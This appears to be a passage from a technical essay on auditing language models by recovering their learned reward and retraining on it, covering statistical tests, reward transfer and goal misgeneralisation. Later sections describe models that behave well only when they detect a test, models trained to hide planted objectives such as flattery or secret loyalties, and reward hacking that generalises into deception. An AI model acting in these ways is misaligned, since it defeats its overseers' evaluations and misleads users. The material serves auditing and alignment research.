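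Researchers should measure KL divergence in both directions. Suppose the retrained model writes meaningless fragments 5% of the time, the original does so once in a million outputs, and the two models otherwise write the same text in the same proportions. The divergence is 0.49 nats when averaged over the retrained model's outputs but 0.05 nats when averaged over the original's, because the original almost never writes the fragments. Averaging over the original's outputs is better at exposing behaviour that retraining has lost, such as a style of apology that the original often uses and the retrained model doesn't. Papers should state whether a KL figure applies to a whole reply or to one token.

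KL divergence requires both models' probabilities, which an outsider may not have. Two-sample tests can work from text alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one to check whether companies that sell access to open models are really running the published version. It compares outputs to the same prompt, and defines the similarity $k$ of two outputs as the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between models $P$ and $Q$ is

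$$\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)],$$

where $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are two independent outputs from $P$, and likewise for $Q$. If the models are the same, outputs from different models are as similar as outputs from one model, and the distance is zero. To get a p-value, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the outputs between the models and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

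With about 10 outputs for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or given a hidden watermark. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning used code and the test used text from Wikipedia.

This sensitivity is a problem for re-RLHF because two RLHF runs on the same reward end with different weights, so a reference rerun would probably fail the test too. Gao and colleagues allow for two acceptable versions of a model by rejecting only if the outputs differ significantly from both. Researchers could extend this rule to several reruns, but with enough data the test would still reject a good retrained model, because the model's distribution will not exactly match that of any rerun.

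The result is more useful as a distance. If the starting model is 0.040 from the original, the retrained model 0.012, and the reference reruns 0.010 on average, then the retrained model has come almost as close as the correct reward would bring it, even if all these distances are statistically significant. Gao and colleagues used about 100 outputs per prompt when estimating distances rather than only detecting a difference.

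The definition of similarity determines what the test can detect. Comparing texts position by position is crude, because one extra word at the start shifts everything after it, and it can give two different models a distance of zero. If we instead set the similarity $k$ to 1 when both outputs are toxic and 0 otherwise, the distance for each prompt is the squared difference between the models' toxicity rates. By changing $k$, researchers can use the same method to compare refusals or wording.

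An auditor often has probabilities for the retrained model but only text from the original. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues that fits this case. For each prompt, the auditor would take one output from the original and about 100 from the retrained model, and rank them by a score based on the retrained model's probabilities. If the models have the same distribution, the original's output is equally likely to have any rank. If it usually ranks near the bottom, the original often produces text that is improbable under the retrained model. This is also a test of exact equality, so the auditor would need to compare the ranks with those from reference reruns.

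### Why the judge must be independent

Suppose the toxicity classifier used as the training reward misses insults phrased as questions, and the original model has learned to use them. The classifier might then measure 4% toxicity where human readers find 7%. A retrained model that never learned to phrase insults this way might be at 7% by both measures. It would look more toxic than the original under the classifier, but an independent judge would find the same rate for both.

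The opposite error arises if the judge resembles the recovered reward. The retrained model may have learned to exploit weaknesses in the encoder behind that reward, and a judge built on the same encoder could miss the resulting toxic text. The judge should therefore use a different encoder and different training data from both rewards, and people should rate a sample of the texts without knowing which model wrote each one.

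The training reward's scores are still worth reporting beside the independent ones. In the example, only one of the two models has learned to insult people with questions, and an independent judge that measured only the overall rate would miss this difference.

An inaccurate judge makes a match easier to get. If a judge catches 70% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, two models with true toxicity rates of 4% and 6% will appear to have rates of 4.7% and 6.1%, which shrinks the gap from 2 percentage points to 1.4. Researchers should measure the judge's error rates against human ratings and narrow the acceptable difference between the models accordingly.

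### A non-significant difference is not a match

Suppose researchers take 100 outputs from each model and find 4 toxic ones from the original and 9 from the retrained model. The difference is not significant ($p \approx 0.15$), but the 95% confidence interval runs from a toxicity rate about 2 percentage points lower in the retrained model to one about 12 points higher. The data are compatible with equal rates, but also with a retrained model that is several times as toxic. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial sellers of model access, likewise warns that failing to find a difference does not prove that a seller is providing the real model.

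An equivalence test requires evidence of a match, not just a failure to find a difference. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then claim a match only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. This is equivalent to running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out differences above the margin's upper limit and one to rule out differences below its lower limit.

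For two models that both have a true toxicity rate $p$, the number of independent outputs needed from each is about

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the margin. The number 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The number 1.282 comes from 80% power, because both one-sided tests have to succeed and each may fail 10% of the time. With $p = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives about 6,600 outputs per model. A margin of 2 points needs only about 1,600. If the true rates are 4% and 4.5%, showing that they differ by less than one point takes about 20,000 outputs per model.

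These figures assume independent outputs, but outputs to the same prompt are correlated because some prompts provoke toxic replies much more often than others. If the correlation is 0.2, ten outputs to one prompt give about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. Giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each prompt can recover much of this loss, if the same prompts tend to provoke toxic replies from both models.

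Sampling more outputs from one pair of models cannot show how the results would change with new training seeds. To claim that the recovered reward generally works as well as the training reward, researchers must treat each training run as one data point. If toxicity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, showing equivalence within one point takes about six retrained models and six reference reruns, with enough outputs from each to make sampling error negligible. If the standard deviation is 1.16 points, as Joselowitz and colleagues reported for their larger original model, it takes about 24 of each.

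The equivalence margin has to be small compared with the change the original tuning produced. If RLHF lowered toxicity by 1.5 points, the untouched starting model would count as a match under a margin of 2 points. Applying the same equivalence test to the starting model and the control models can reveal this problem. If any of them passes, the margin is too wide or the measure is too easy to match.

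Requiring equivalence on several measures does not increase the risk of a false match, but it makes a true match harder to establish. When the models are equivalent, five independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only 33% of the time.

Ordinary significance tests are still appropriate for the control rewards, which are supposed to differ from the reference reruns. A permutation test shuffles the control and reference labels among the models and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. Three models per group are too few, because six models can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%. The minimum is 2.9% with four models per group and 0.8% with five.

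### Reading the results

In this table, "matches" means that an equivalence test succeeded or, for distances between models, that the distance is no larger than the noise floor.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Retrained models match on every measure and all control rewards fail | The recovered reward trains this starting model much as the training reward does, at least on prompts like these |
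| Retrained models match, but so do models trained on random or shuffled rewards | Reinforcement learning itself caused the change, so the match is no evidence for the reward |
| The target rate matches, but a word list does equally well | The recovered reward opposes the behaviour in some form, and the measure is too easy to show more |
| The target rate matches, but agreement by prompt or KL divergence is much worse than for reruns | The models reach the same rate in different ways |
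| The target rate matches, but fluency or length collapses | The retrained model is exploiting errors in the reward |
| The retrained model changes in the same direction as the original but goes further | The reward's scale or the KL coefficient is wrong |
| The copied model matches and the retrained model does not | The outputs contained enough information, and extraction or reinforcement learning lost some of it |
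| The retrained model matches on unfamiliar prompts and the copied model does not | The reward captures something more general than the sampled text |
| The retrained model is closer to the original than the reruns are | The reward has also picked up accidental habits of that one training run |
| Some recovered rewards produce a match and others fail badly | Extraction is unstable, and reporting only the best reward would be misleading |
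| An independent judge finds a match, but the retrained model scores worse on the training reward | The original probably exploits mistakes in the training reward that the recovered reward does not share |
| The reruns are about as far from the original as the starting model is | The original tuning was too weak or too noisy for the test to show anything |

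## What would a match show about the incentives the model learned?

A match most directly shows that the recovered reward is enough to produce the original model's behaviour in the tested setting. It can also support the claim that the recovered reward and the training reward are interchangeable in that setting, if the experiment includes reference reruns and control rewards. It gives little evidence about other settings, or about what the original model now tends to pursue.

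### Four claims

Suppose a model retrained on a recovered reward matches a detoxified original. People could draw four different conclusions from this.

| Claim | Meaning | What a match contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Training this starting model on the recovered reward, with prompts like these, produces the observed behaviour | Shows it directly |
| Local equivalence | In the same setting, the recovered reward and the training reward produce the same model, apart from differences between runs | Supports it if the match is as close as between reference reruns and control rewards fail |
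| Transfer | The two rewards also produce the same model from other starting models and on other kinds of prompt | Little evidence |
| Disposition | The recovered reward describes what the original model tends to pursue, including in new situations | Little evidence |

Transfer compares two rewards, while disposition compares a reward with a model. Either can hold without the other.

### The case for a strong reading

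Bou and colleagues call successful retraining "strong, policy-level evidence" that they have recovered a faithful representation of the model's true training objective. In their abstract, they go further and present the method as a way "to verify what LLMs are truly trying to achieve". That second claim is about the model's disposition rather than its training reward, and the retraining experiment provides little evidence about disposition.

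A match would be meaningful evidence for two reasons. First, retraining is a demanding test, and Bou's first-round reward failed it. Second, the recovered reward is small. With one weight per feature, the reward for Llama-3.2-1B probably has about 2,000 weights, too few to store a separate instruction for every prompt. If it reproduces the behaviour on new prompts, it has probably captured something general, although it relies heavily on the frozen encoder's features.

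Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give a related reason for studying rewards: a goal is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. They borrow Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a visitor to a strange city who can't predict which way a friend driving them to the airport will turn at each junction, but can predict that they will arrive there. This is a reason to look for a simple reward, but the simple reward that IRL finds may still be wrong.

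Beigi and colleagues claim less than Bou's team. They write that their method only needs to recover an objective that explains how tuning changed the behaviour and supports interventions on individual features, and that this objective doesn't have to be the exact training reward.

Full retraining on the exact log ratio reproduces any original model, however it was trained, so a match alone can't establish that a reward of this kind shaped the original. This is the main theoretical objection to the strong reading.

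### A wrong reward that trains a good policy

Michaud and colleagues found a learned reward that followed the wrong rule but would still pass a retraining test. In their small grid world, an agent earns one point for reaching a goal square in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner. They fitted a reward network directly to the true rewards for an expert's moves. Fitting to known rewards should be easier than inferring a reward from behaviour, so the failure is not specific to IRL.

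The network's scores closely matched the true reward in ordinary play, but it had learned to give one point whenever no goal square was visible and zero otherwise. This rule matches the true reward in ordinary play because the agent covers the goal square when it reaches it. The team confirmed the rule by testing the network on hand-made images. When they deleted the goal square, the score was close to 1 even though the agent hadn't reached a goal. When they added many goal squares, the score was negative even though the agent had reached one.

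Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners. Reaching one goal now left the other visible, so the network scored success at about 0 and everything else slightly below 0. Policies trained on these scores still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward. But in a world containing an object that removes all the goal squares, an agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn no true reward.

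In the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score displayed on the screen. Hiding the display made the predicted rewards much noisier, but a policy trained on them still earned 540 points, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display visible, the figures were 712 and 1,746. Hiding the display therefore didn't make the policy trained on the learned reward do worse relative to the one trained on the true reward, so an auditor couldn't have identified the learned reward's reliance on the display from the policies' results.

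Something similar could happen with text. Suppose a starting model's insults nearly always address the reader as "you", and its polite replies to the same prompts seldom do. A reward that penalises "you" could then lower toxicity about as much as the training reward did. But in customer service, where polite replies often address the reader, the same reward would teach the assistant to avoid "you" even when it is being polite.

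### When a recovered reward carries over

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward transfer by changing the environment before training a new agent. In adversarial IRL, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an agent's, while the agent learns to fool it. The researchers then extract a reward from the classifier.

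If this reward can depend on both the state and the action, it converges to the log probability that the expert takes that action in that state. It therefore scores each action by how good it was in the original environment. In one task, the expert had to go around the left side of a wall to reach a target. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. Agents trained on state-action rewards kept trying the blocked route, while agents trained on a state-only reward consistently reached the target because that reward encoded where to go.

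A second task used a simulated four-legged "ant". The table combines the ant's scores on a standard benchmark with its scores after the team shrank and disabled two of its legs.

| Agent | Standard ant | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | 1,538 | 316 |
| Direct copy of the expert's policy (GAIL) | 1,359 | −59 |
| Trained with a state-only recovered reward | 1,089 | 130 |

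The copied policy was closer to the expert on the standard ant than the policy trained on the state-only reward, but it couldn't move the disabled ant forward at all. So the policy that matched the expert more closely in the original setting did worse in the new one, where the state-only reward still led to only 41% of the score possible with the true reward.

For language models, the log ratio resembles a state-action reward because it scores the reply itself. This matters in conversations, where the user is part of the environment. Suppose tuning taught a model to ask clarifying questions because cooperative users answered them and then got better help. A recovered reward that gives points for the question itself would also encourage the model to ask users who never answer.

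Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, a state-only recovered reward transfers to any change in dynamics (the rules for how actions lead to new states), given a technical condition on the original environment. A reward for whether the user's problem was solved might have this form. Toxicity is less suitable, since people object to the reply itself.

Observing the expert in several environments also helps, but the environments have to differ enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the expert prefers the second. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state, so the expert acts at random, and a reward for being in the first state fits this behaviour perfectly. In the second environment, one action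 has a very slight effect. In principle this identifies the true reward, but the opposite reward still fits almost perfectly, and a small sample could easily favour it. In a third environment, where actions have a real effect, an agent trained on the opposite reward seeks the first state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between two environments by an angle $\theta$, which is zero when they leave the same ambiguity in the reward. Their bound on the error in any new environment is proportional to

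$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is how far the experts are from optimal under the recovered reward. Halving a small angle therefore makes the bound about four times as large. They also prove that a reward recovered in one environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones. The constants in these bounds tend to be very large, so the results are more useful for choosing environments than for certifying a particular reward.

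*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses the environments automatically. It first samples every environment in turn, then keeps requesting demonstrations where they would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to recover an equally transferable reward. An auditor could choose simulated users or tools the same way.

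However, this theory assumes that the expert acts optimally for the same reward in every environment. A finished language model is not retrained when the auditor changes the simulated user, so its behaviour with the new user shows how its training generalised, which may differ from what the training reward favours. Villin and colleagues allow for imperfect experts by adding an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality, but that error could be large in the unfamiliar situations that an auditor most wants to understand.

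### What the trained model pursues

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens some of a model's tendencies during training, and that the finished model need not pursue reward itself. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows in experiments that an agent can stay competent in a new situation but pursue something other than its training reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, a term they take from Shah and colleagues.

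In their CoinRun experiment, an agent earned ten points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end, even though the reward had been correct throughout. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Suppose an auditor recovers a reward for reaching the coin from this agent's behaviour on the original levels, then trains a new agent with that reward on the same levels. The new agent would probably also learn to run right, because Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds. It would then match the original agent both on the original levels and on levels with moved coins. Training on a reward for reaching the right-hand end would probably produce the same match. The original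 agent was trained on the coin reward, but the right-hand-end reward better describes what it does. Retraining can't distinguish the two rewards, because training on the coin reward again tends to produce another agent that runs right.

To learn which reward better describes the original agent's disposition, the auditor has to watch that agent in situations where the two rewards differ. If the auditor also uses data from levels with moved coins, IRL will favour a reward for reaching the right-hand end. The recovered reward will then describe the agent better but be further from the training reward.

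Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour in the new environment, one in which it optimises some reward and one in which it follows an arbitrary policy. This requires the probability that an agent with a given reward would behave as observed. One option they mention is to train agents on that reward and record what they do, though they consider this to take too much computation in practice. This option is close to re-RLHF. If the agents were trained on the original levels, the coin reward would explain running past the coin quite well. It would explain it badly under the usual IRL formula, which makes high-reward behaviour more probable. Training agents therefore tests which reward could have produced the agent, while the IRL formula tests which reward the agent's behaviour serves.

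An agent may also lack a single goal. The CoinRun agent's actor, which chose its moves, and its critic, which predicted its future reward, had learned different proxies for the coin.

Evidence from games may not carry over to language models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports a conjecture that goal misgeneralisation, rather than a faulty reward, explains why InstructGPT competently answered questions about committing crimes. The paper calls the example speculative. RLHF meets one theoretical condition for goal misgeneralisation because it approximately maximises an average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that the problem is possible under this kind of training. If honesty and agreeing with the user lead to different answers on only one prompt in 10,000, a model that always agrees can still have a nearly perfect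 average reward.

A model may also learn more than its reward directly encourages. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that apparently harmless shortcuts can generalise into deception. A recovered reward might correctly show that the model was rewarded for passing faulty tests, without showing that it had also become more likely to mislead people in other situations.

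### A model that can tell it is being tested

Retraining provides new information about the recovered reward, but none about the original model beyond what its sampled outputs already contained. This matters if the original model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can respond to signs of evaluation, and evaluators see only a finite set of interactions, good behaviour in the evaluation can't distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that does so only when tested. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply when a prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit.

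Suppose an auditor samples a model like this with obvious toxicity tests. The recovered reward favours politeness, and the retrained model is polite everywhere. The two models match on every test prompt, but the original still insults people when it detects no test. The proof doesn't show how common such models are, and it doesn't rule out finding violations with behavioural tests. Samples from real use would help if they lacked the signs the model uses to detect a test. Santos-Grueiro recommends looking at internal signals as well as behaviour.

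### Tests that separate the claims

Retraining a different starting model tests whether the recovered reward transfers. Suppose the training reward subtracts three points for sarcastic insults, the recovered reward has no such penalty, and the KL coefficient is 1. The table shows how often two starting models would write sarcastic insults after full training.

| Before training | After training on the training reward | After training on the recovered reward |
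|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 10% |

The flaw would be obvious when training from the second starting model, but detecting it from the first would take a very large sample. The comparison requires running RLHF from the second starting model with the training reward as well as the recovered one. An auditor who doesn't know the training reward might instead use two sizes of a commercial model, recovering a reward from the small one and using it to try to reproduce the large one. This works only if the company trained both with the same reward.

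If prompts from new domains appear only in the final evaluation, they test whether the two models generalise alike. The models can do so even if the recovered reward is misleading, as the CoinRun case suggests. Retraining on the new prompts tests the recovered reward in those domains, and the result should be compared with a model trained on the same prompts with the training reward. The most informative prompts are those for which explanations that previously made the same predictions now make different ones, such as customer-service requests for the reward that penalises "you".

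In an edit test, the auditor changes one part of the recovered reward and predicts how a retrained model will change. If part of the reward seems to favour refusal phrases, the auditor removes it, retrains from the starting model, and checks whether refusals fall while other behaviour stays much the same. Removing a random part of similar size serves as a control.

Beigi and colleagues' repairs resemble this test, but they start from the tuned model and penalise distance from it. Write the recovered reward as $C+H$, where $H$ is the part that drives the hacking, and suppose the KL coefficient matches the reward's scale. The tuned model is then proportional to $\pi_0e^{C+H}$. Training it further on $C$ alone leads to $\pi_0e^{2C+H}$, which doubles $C$ but keeps the full hacking incentive. Training it on $C-H$ leads to $\pi_0e^{2C}$, where $H$ cancels. This may help explain why penalising the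 hacking features worked better than deleting them. A clean edit test would train the starting model on $C$, with $\pi_0e^{C}$ as the target.

A reward is easier to edit when people can read it. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to search for rewards written as program code, and trains strong policies on them in simulated robotics, grid worlds and phone tasks. An auditor could delete a single line of such a reward and predict the effect. This is harder with a neural reward, where one feature may contribute to several behaviours.

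A successful edit test shows that part of the recovered reward causes a behaviour in newly trained models. If researchers know the original training reward, they can make the corresponding edit to it and check whether both retrained models change in the same way. A matching change is much stronger evidence that the two rewards are equivalent. Neither result shows that the original model represents or pursues that part of the reward.

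### Models with planted objectives

Models with planted objectives would make a good test bed, since researchers know what they should find. Marks and colleagues built one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) adds 56 more based on Llama 3.3 70B, along with smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was then trained not to admit it.

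No one appears to have published a re-RLHF trial on a model with a planted objective. To run one, researchers could sample replies from an AuditBench model and its starting model, recover a reward, retrain the starting model on it, and check whether the planted behaviour returns. Sheshadri and colleagues provide a measure for that check, the share of 50 tailored scenarios in which a model clearly shows its behaviour. They tell each model in a system prompt that it is a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, so both models should get the same system prompt during sampling.

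Flattery should return fairly easily because it affects many ordinary replies, but a secret loyalty may not. If the loyalty shows up on one prompt in 1,000, a set of 20,000 pairs contains only about 20 examples. Researchers should therefore recover one reward from general prompts and another from prompts that include topics relevant to the loyalty. If only the second reward reproduces the loyalty, the method depends on the auditor already suspecting it.

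The denials would need a separate measurement. If the extraction prompts never ask about hidden behaviour, the recovered reward is unlikely to favour denying it. The retrained model might then show the behaviour and also disclose it when asked, which would make it easier to audit than the original.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours by fine-tuning models on conversations that showed them or documents that described them. There was no training reward for the behaviour, so these models can test whether a recovered reward is sufficient to reproduce it, but not whether that reward is equivalent to a training reward. If flattery returned, it would also show that a match doesn't require the original to have learned from a reward. To test equivalence, researchers would have to plant the behaviour with RLHF, for example by using a toxicity reward with a small added bonus for praising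 a fictional brand. They could then make the bonus depend on the topic and check whether the recovered reward does too.

The recovered reward should also help someone who doesn't already know which incentives the model learned. In AuditBench, an AI investigator with ordinary chat access found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. Researchers could give the investigator the recovered reward or the retrained model and measure how much its success rate improves. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tools can turn up useful evidence without helping the investigator, so a readable reward may not be enough.

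Retraining would also have to be weighed against methods that take less compute. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes planting three odd objectives in two models, including promotion of a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The paper trains a sparse autoencoder on the parts of the models' internal states that a set of reference models couldn't account for. The autoencoder ranked the planted objective first in all six reported runs, without any retraining.

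### When the models do not match

Michaud and colleagues note that when a policy trained on a learned reward fails, it is often unclear whether the reward or the reinforcement learning caused the failure. A mismatch therefore counts against sufficiency only for the algorithm, settings and amount of training used. It doesn't rule out the other three claims. For example, a reward might describe the original model's disposition well but give nearly equal scores to everything the starting model writes, so training barely changes that model.

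How the retrained model fails can help identify the cause. If it writes incoherent text on new prompts, it may have lost abilities during training, and the result is weak evidence about which goal the reward encourages. If its replies are fluent and polite but avoid every difficult question, while the original model answers them, the recovered reward probably favours avoidance.

Researchers can also remove reinforcement learning from the comparison by sampling 16 replies per prompt from the starting model and keeping the one that the recovered reward scores highest. If these replies resemble the original model's and the retrained model's don't, the mismatch more likely comes from reinforcement learning than from the recovered reward. Choosing the best of 16 moves the output distribution by at most about 1.8 nats, so this check suits lightly tuned models best. For a heavily tuned model, the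 16 replies might not include one like the original's, even if the recovered reward is correct. Researchers who have the training reward can check for this by running the same selection with it.
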